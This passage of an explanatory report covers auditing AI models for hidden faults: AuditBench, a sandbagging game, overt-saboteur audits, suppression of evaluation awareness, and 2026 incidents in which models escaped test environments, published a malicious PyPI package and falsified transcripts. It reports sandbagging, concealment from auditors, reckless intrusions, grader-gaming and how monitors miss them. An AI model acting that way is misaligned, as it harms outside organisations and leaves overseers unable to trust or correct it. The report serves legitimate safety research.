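The effect of white-box tools depended on how the target had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets trained on documents with the weaker concealment method. On targets trained on conversations with the same method, the rate changed by less than a percentage point. With the stronger concealment method, agents did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on targets trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations.

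Among black-box tools, text completion with a helper reached a success rate of 86.6% on the document-trained targets with weaker concealment, perhaps because completing raw text resembles their training. On conversation-trained targets with stronger concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across all configurations was 22.2%.

The averages also obscure cases where a white-box tool helped a lot. One behaviour was to express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when specific legislation came up. On an easier target with this behaviour, agents with only chat found it in one run of 16. Agents with an SAE found it in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted them to ask about policy. Activation Oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the black-box tools with a helper led to 15 each.

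Later work has tried to make models describe their own planted behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours. With these weights added, an AuditBench target often reported what it had learned to hide. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench now gives 58.0% for its own best tool, which is inconsistent with that comparison and leaves the size of the lead uncertain. With the adapter, a replica of the model that exploits its reward model revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never the aim behind them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved a related method by averaging the weights of its training models to create new models, which raised correct self-descriptions on AuditBench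 targets by 4.7 points.

### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. They found that tools could provide this evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often fail to use a helpful tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. When they could prefill the target's response, they often chose words the target would probably have begun with anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper model solves this by making the varied attempts that the agent does not.

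A tool can also distract an agent from work that would have succeeded. Petri had already held long conversations with each target, and agents could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with only chat. But they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with only chat. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered targets often confessed to faults they did not have and the agents investigated those faults.

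Finally, agents may see the evidence but fail to work out what it means. On the target that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. These were close to the planted behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more and more cheerful over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as flattery.

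An explanation can therefore be faithful and still not improve an investigation. Checking whether a clue fits a known fault is easy, but an auditor has to go from the clue to the right fault among thousands of possible ones. The gap may narrow as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available. These results measure what one agent could do with the tools in a limited amount of time, so they don't show that the tools carry no information.

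### Ten guesses and no sound models

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, and it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. This scoring suits discovery, because enough of the guesses are right to be worth checking. At a success rate of 58%, 1,000 runs produce 10,000 guesses, of which at least 580, or 5.8%, are right. That is well above the 2% needed to make a lead worth checking when a check takes one day and finding a real fault is worth 50 days.

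However, every target in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark's success rate overstates how often a guess would be right on a model that may be sound. If only one model in ten had a fault, the share of right guesses would fall to about 0.58%. If each check took a day, checking the guesses would then be worthwhile only if finding the fault was worth more than about 172 days of work. Checking may be more worthwhile than in this example, because real models may have several faults each and many guesses take minutes to check.

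The benchmark has no fault-free targets, so it can't measure a false positive rate. The agent also submits ten guesses whatever it finds, so a committee that treated any guess as an alarm would get one on every model. Before using the agent at a release gate, the committee would need a rule for turning its output into a verdict. It could count only guesses that a follow-up test confirms, though this would lose some of the agent's successes.

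Suppose, generously, that the rule lost none of them and never flagged a sound model. With a prior risk of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 models are faulty. A tool with 58% sensitivity misses 42 of those and passes all 900 sound ones, so the risk that remains after a clean result is 42/942, or about 4.5%.

| Targets and tools | Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Document-trained, weaker concealment; best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |
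| All targets; best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| All targets; chat alone | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Conversation-trained, stronger concealment; average over tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |

A clean result could therefore remove most of the risk or hardly any of it, depending on which targets resemble the fault the committee is worried about.

Running the agent several times would help less than the averages suggest, because some behaviours are easy to find with a given tool and others are hard. Using chat alone, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17 of 64. In the extreme case, a tool that always finds the same half of all faults and never finds the rest would have a sensitivity of 50% no matter how many times it was run.

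The number of targets also limits how high a sensitivity the test can demonstrate. A tool that found the fault in all 56 targets would have shown a sensitivity of at least about 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If only the 14 behaviours count as independent cases, that lower bound drops to 81%. Both are below the 99.2% that a committee would need to bring a 10% risk down to 0.1%.

### The sandbagging game

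The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that did include sound models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared three sound models and two that sandbagged, meaning that they concealed their capabilities in tests, and a blue team had to tell them apart. A laboratory that relies on tests of dangerous capabilities could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

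The sandbagging models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the red team could use to prove that the models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of computer security challenges. Oak's "password" was an unusual way of indenting the description of its tools. The red team trained both models to imitate a real, weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave two of the sound models odd but harmless habits to draw suspicion.

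The blue team estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, first after 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, and again after another 80 in which it could.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
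| Maple | Sound, but switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It flagged all three sound models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple. The team's percentages are probably more extreme than its beliefs, because to win it had to put at least 90% on each sandbagging model and at most 50% on each sound one.

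In each phase the team caught one of the two sandbagging models, but in the second phase it also flagged two of the three sound models. With a sensitivity of s = 1/2 and a false positive rate of f = 2/3, a clean result would multiply the odds of a fault by 1.5, so a committee that believed the team would have been worse off than one that ignored it. Five models are far too few to take that number literally, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates. The example still shows that a sensitivity means little without a false positive rate, because the team's result would have looked like a modest success if the game had included no sound models.

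Most of the mistakes in the first phase came from behavioural evidence. The team tried many prompts and looked for surprising improvements, but some sound models improved more than Cedar did. Yew was a copy of the reference model, which the team knew to be sound, with extra layers that did nothing. The team found Yew suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

Linear probes for deception did better than anything else in that phase. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, and rose more consistently than on any other model. But the probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probe did not register more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password.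 This result did not mislead the team, because they had also asked Oak to underperform on purpose and the scores had not risen then either.

The blue team had correct evidence about Cedar but did not act on it, because they could not tell whether the probes had detected deception or something that merely accompanied it. Their caution was reasonable, given how the same probes behaved on the sound models. Without an error rate for probes on models like these, they could not judge how much to rely on the scores.

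In the second phase, the team trained every model except Yew, which they had no time for, on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for a large jump in the model's score. Cedar improved so much that the team became confident it had been underperforming deliberately. The method would have raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it there. Baobab was sound but gained ten points on a set of science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance without first trying to establish whether it was deliberate. A false alarm then does little harm, because the training only raises a sound model's test score slightly.

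Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. On those models, some of the most active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature during tests related to explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, even though the model had refused nothing. A blue team could easily have read that as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

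Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to Cedar and Oak. Some kind of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of the two models' responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench targets that do not sandbag, so one such response roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Comparing rates over many responses could give stronger evidence, since the rate was higher for these two models than for any model without sandbagging. But the responses did not describe how Cedar and Oak actually underperformed, and the researchers knew which models sandbagged.

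### A game with overt saboteurs

The result was much better in a far easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models had no sabotage training.

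Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who plays a similar role in real audits had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each of the others less than 50%. He used only transcripts and automated scores, without interpretability tools.

The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected the sabotage, but averaging hid it because the sound models also misbehaved in scattered ways. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Flagging every model that scored worse than Anthropic's released model would have caught all three saboteurs, but it would also have wrongly flagged both sound models.

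Of these games, this one is closest to a release decision. It shows that the audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, but it gives only loose bounds on the error rates. Three successes out of three are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and zero false alarms on two sound models are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest error to be much harder to detect.

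### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A sensitivity measured on planted faults applies to natural ones only if auditors would find both about equally often. Planted faults may well be easier to find. Red teams usually add them in a short burst of narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A fault that builds up over the whole of training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

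Shenoy and colleagues usually trained their adapter on an ordinary model and then used it to look for behaviours that someone had added later. In a small experiment with two behaviours, they instead trained it on a model that already had the behaviour. The share of responses that correctly described the behaviour fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without an adapter. The drop suggests that a fault present from the start is harder to reveal than a recent addition.

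The training data also describes many planted faults in words. The target in the reward-model game was trained on documents that treat reward-model bias as a known phenomenon, and the NLA's descriptions used nearly the same phrase. A fault that arises because training happened to reward it may have no such description, which could make it harder to find. AuditBench supports this concern, since agents did much better on targets trained on documents than on targets trained on examples. Natural faults could be closer to those learned from examples, but nobody has established that.

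Other differences can make planted faults harder to find than natural ones. Red teams train their models to defeat auditors, whereas most natural faults are accidents that nobody has tried to hide. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might need to reason about when to do so, and auditors could then read that reasoning. But such a model might also resist the kind of training that restored Cedar's performance. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities open.

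Red teams also cannot be sure that the planted fault is the only one. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that targets sometimes continued past their own reply and invented the user's response. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from targets with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced the fault to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and reran the experiments. An agent that had reported it would have received no credit, because the benchmark scores only the planted behaviour. In a game that includes models with no planted fault, reporting a real fault in one of them would count as a false alarm. For example, one such model in Treutlein and colleagues' study gave a plainly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system.

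Evidence from natural faults consists mostly of case studies, such as the one in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers choose which cases to publish, so the cases show that a tool can help but not how often it does. Auditing games measure how often a tool helps, but they do so on planted faults, which may not be the kind that matters most.

Comparisons between tools are no safer than the rates themselves, even though an unrealistic fault affects every tool in the game. In AuditBench, white-box tools added nearly seven points on document-trained targets with weaker concealment but took away nearly four on conversation-trained targets with stronger concealment. A laboratory that had tested only the easier targets would have adopted tools that made its agents worse on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on targets trained in several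 ways, because nobody knows which of these targets future models will resemble.

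## How laboratories use interpretability before release and after incidents

When a laboratory audits its own new model, nobody knows which faults it has, so the auditors can't grade their work as they could in an auditing game. They have to decide how far to trust their tools' results. Developers publish part of this reasoning in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release, and in risk reports, which assess the danger from several models together. Most of the detailed public examples involving white-box tools come from Anthropic.

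### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to act badly for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence against it. The older Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out a similar explanation for the model's low rates of deception.

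Anthropic's researchers first compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a version from partway through its training. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features whose activity had increased most on tests of misalignment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, several of the top ten features related to fake or fictional content. On the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured these features only while the model was reading the prompts, so its own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

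The feature labels suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers changed the activation h at every token to

h′ = h − cv

where v is a direction that may represent being tested and c sets the strength of the change. Ten of their directions came from the SAE. They made four more by subtracting the activation for one prompt from the activation for another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

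Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero. Ten randomly chosen SAE features applied at the same strength produced no harmful actions, which is evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

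| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Highest rate with awareness suppressed | Harmful actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The experiment cannot establish that the model's true rate of misalignment is 8%, although some readers have interpreted it that way. The researchers adjusted the strength of the change to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 directions. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest of the 14 would reach 8% about half the time. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because suppressing one direction may not have completely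 removed the model's awareness.

What the directions represent is also uncertain. One might combine awareness of tests with something about ethics, though Anthropic considered this less likely and could not rule it out. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without the written reasoning that usually comes first. Anthropic thought that altering the model might simply have damaged its reasoning.

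The researchers therefore looked for evidence in unaltered behaviour, collecting 1,000 responses from the earlier version and excluding those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four SAE features was slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were harmful. The features probably play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of it.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. Even after suppression removed some of the advantage of recognising tests, the model took harmful actions less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. This comparison is more useful for a release decision than the 8% itself. It doesn't require the SAE to be faithful in general, but it does require that suppressing the directions made the model less aware of tests without also making it more careful about harm.

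In the same investigation, none of the features that changed during training seemed to concern deception or secrecy. But Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight" and did not treat them as ruling out strategic deception.

### Audits of later Claude models

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to investigate why the model had ignored a rigged tool's answer and reported its own. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present such findings as case studies that they checked by independent methods. This check was only partly independent, because the graph is also an approximate account of the same network. In the language-switching case, by contrast, they found training examples that anyone could read.

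The laboratory did not need this explanation before deciding on release. The transcript already showed that the model had left out the tool's conflicting result, which is a fault whatever the cause. The explanation is more useful for choosing a repair. If the model relies on its own arithmetic over its tools, developers might train it to report disagreements, but a plan to deceive the user would be a more serious problem.

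Anthropic published another system card, with a broad alignment assessment, for the later Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of that assessment, reports that interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. However, a representation of concealment is weaker evidence than an act of concealment, since it may be active because the situation involves secrets.

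The best-documented decision about Mythos Preview's attention to graders was based on text the model had written openly. During training in February 2026, it began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic responded by discarding three days of training and changing the training tasks. If a model considered its graders without writing about them, white-box tools might provide the first warning, but developers would have less evidence to confirm it.

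Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic put through 24 hours of alignment testing before making it available in its agentic tools. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. This is closer than the other examples to a gate that uses interpretability. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, but according to *Section 4a* they failed to catch the most concerning behaviours. The clean result was therefore weak evidence, even though interpretability researchers took part.

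A worrying result from a model's internals does not necessarily prevent release. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This finding affected Anthropic's description of the fault more than its decision to release the models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview.

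The November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). A reviewer who reads its written reasoning may therefore see less of how it reached a decision. A laboratory that had measured how often such reviews caught faults in an earlier model could not assume the same rate for Mythos 5.2.

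### Release conditions and the August risk report

Anthropic's release process, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safeguards to capabilities. For Sonnet 4.5, the company tested how much the model could help someone obtain a biological weapon. On one kind of task, a score below 50% would have ruled out dangerous ability at the level in question, and a score above 80% would have suggested it. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% and 88% on two such tasks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination from all the evidence. Anthropic released the model with its third level of safeguards. The evidence for that decision could include the suppression experiment, but the thresholds were based on task performance.

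No laboratory is publicly known to require a particular result from examining a model's internals as a condition of release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to the company's scaling policy. These are new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the dates the reports cover, redactions, and governance and review.

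Interpretability can have more influence on the report's argument about misalignment, because the alignment assessments it relies on include white-box work. One of its claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and still unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". It rests on four narrower claims:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely.
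- The actual training process was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four claims could support alone. This is reasonable to the extent that the claims can fail independently, but some may share mistakes. Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes partly from similar assessments, so a fault they cannot detect would make both the first and last claims look better supported than they are. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken both claims.

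The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

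Reviewers with this level of access can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence cited for it. They cannot rerun an NLA, examine the activations, or measure how often an audit would miss a fault. Their review therefore checks Anthropic's reasoning but gives little independent support to the white-box results behind it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

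### A model that OpenAI held back

A laboratory can withhold a model because of poor alignment test results, even without evidence from the model's internals. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI may have used white-box tools to find or understand these behavioural faults, but the reported reasons for holding the model back don't depend on such tools.

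A committee can withhold a model for such faults without knowing what causes them. Releasing a repaired version is harder to justify, because the committee needs evidence that the repair removed the fault everywhere, not just in the tests.

Google DeepMind's best-documented use of interpretability in a product is at runtime. Its experiments informed the probes used against misuse in Gemini. Those probes help determine how requests are handled after release, whereas OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's audits informed decisions about whether and how to release a model.

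### Investigating the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Laboratories also use interpretability after an incident to find out why a known fault occurred. A false explanation can lead developers to make the wrong repair and can mislead the public about how serious the fault was.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

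The incident that concerned Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. To steal credentials from its fictional target, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, because the models' written reasoning regularly described them that way. It has since withdrawn that explanation, and writes in its full assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the assessment, researchers also paused the transcripts to ask the models questions, reran the transcripts with altered evidence, and applied two interpretability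 tools.

#### Evidence from questions and reruns

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. They showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding transcript, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only three outputs, or about 1%, as real in its reasoning, and had described most of the others as part of the simulation.

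Next, they altered the evidence just before the model committed to uploading the package. With stronger signs that the network was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. When they added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model dropped its original upload plan every time, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

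A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seemed to make it continue.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Most of the support for this comes from experiments that compare the model's behaviour under different conditions and do not require explaining its activations.

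#### Evidence from the model's internals

Investigators used the interpretability tools to examine a narrower question, whether Mythos 5 represented the network as real while describing it as simulated. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored slightly higher than usual at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The ratio is only 1.4, so this sign of doubt would barely change an investigator's opinion.

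The NLA's results look stronger. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model's reasoning described a payment page as simulated, while the NLA's description referred to a real Stripe checkout page.

However, that conclusion may have come from the NLA rather than from the model it was explaining. The NLA's verbalizer is an adapted copy of the model, and separate copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the same evidence as real. If an activation contained details of the payment page, the verbalizer could have inferred that the page was real even though the model had represented it as part of a simulation. To interpret the 19%, investigators would need to know how often the same NLA's explanations describe a network as real when a model is working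 in an actual simulation.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation when the model answered their questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a benign interpretation, which is that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA may only have described the text.

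In a second incident, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of outside organisations, then stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that a target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Those answers are the right kind of control, but there may have been few of them. If they were only the 15 in which the model said no and did stop, there would be about an even chance of finding no signs, even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

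Anthropic considers the white-box evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state weak, and inconclusive by itself. It most trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But relying on written reasoning alone led to the mistake in July. Experience doesn't make such evidence faithful, though it may help investigators judge when the evidence is likely to mislead.

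#### What followed from the investigation

Anthropic added safeguards before it had an explanation of the models' internal states, which its researchers were still inspecting. By August 31 it had deployed a classifier to block attempts to escape a test environment and moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into more secure environments. These safeguards would be useful whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation or ignored what it knew.

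The investigation also showed that the pre-release audit had failed to reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. White-box tools alone cannot make up for a missing test, because they read activations only from inputs that someone has chosen to run. In the researchers' simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

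A separate incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because this happened in about one in five runs, investigators can compare many runs. The PyPI incident occurred in a single run, so investigators relied on reruns from different points in its transcript.

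Investigators of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 depended even more on transcripts. AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

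This matters because the agents had tried to alter the record. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skilful falsification. Stored activations could have provided a second record, but investigators would still have needed tools to interpret long, complicated episodes.

### Why Anthropic wants to monitor activations

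In a December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously pursued mainly a long-term plan to understand whole networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape future models. He adds that incident investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances influenced its decision.

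He argues for monitoring activations because written reasoning may reveal less as models become more capable. Besides the result for Mythos 5.2, he cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations could still work when a model writes little about what it is doing.

The PyPI incident supports his argument. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set of monitors checks the model's reasoning after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A simple probe does not follow an argument, so a model's reasoning could not affect it in the same way.

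A probe for knowingly harmful actions might also have failed to flag the behaviour if biased reasoning had led Mythos 5 to represent the network as simulated. The white-box evidence is too weak to establish whether biased reasoning had this effect. A probe for attempts to reach outside systems would not depend on how the model represented the network, but it might add little to a monitor that reads the model's actions. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, and Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents.

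The rarity of such incidents also limits what any monitor can establish alone. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents had occurred in seven runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those transcripts would have produced about 481,000 false alarms. Anthropic's first scan used little compute and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. An activation monitor could improve the first scan, but a second check would still be needed.

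Monitoring activations during training also risks teaching the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects. When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding evasion. It had also found that some runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Activation monitors would need similar protection to remain informative.

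### Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, explains how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chooses its work. The team had given up complete understanding of models as a goal a year earlier. It now looks for problems that stand in the way of safely developing AI with broadly human-level abilities and that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to solve.

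Their motivating example is the suppression of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. It supports their case well, because the researchers learned something relevant to a release without understanding the mechanism. Some of the directions the researchers used came from a single pair of short prompts, which is far simpler than a complete account of how the model recognises tests. They could also measure the outcome, which was the rate of harmful actions.

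One objection is that success on selected problems gives little assurance about others. The suppression experiment produced no harmful actions on the financial crimes test, so a team that used only that test might have concluded that awareness did not matter. Partial understanding can help auditors find a fault or compare two models, but it cannot support a claim that no faults remain. Nanda accepts this limit because he doubts that interpretability will provide that assurance.

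In a passage of the post that Henry quotes, his team also acknowledges that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks that agents carry out in complex environments. The cybersecurity incidents involved tasks of this kind, and the NLA's weak evidence about them is consistent with the warning.

A different objection is that the team may have given up on fuller understanding too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. He attributes this mainly to weak tools and flaws in the network's design. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, he found that 99–100%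 of the neurons in that layer were. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network directly, without a surrogate such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They would avoid reconstruction errors, but could still label a neuron wrongly or misunderstand how neurons work together. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.
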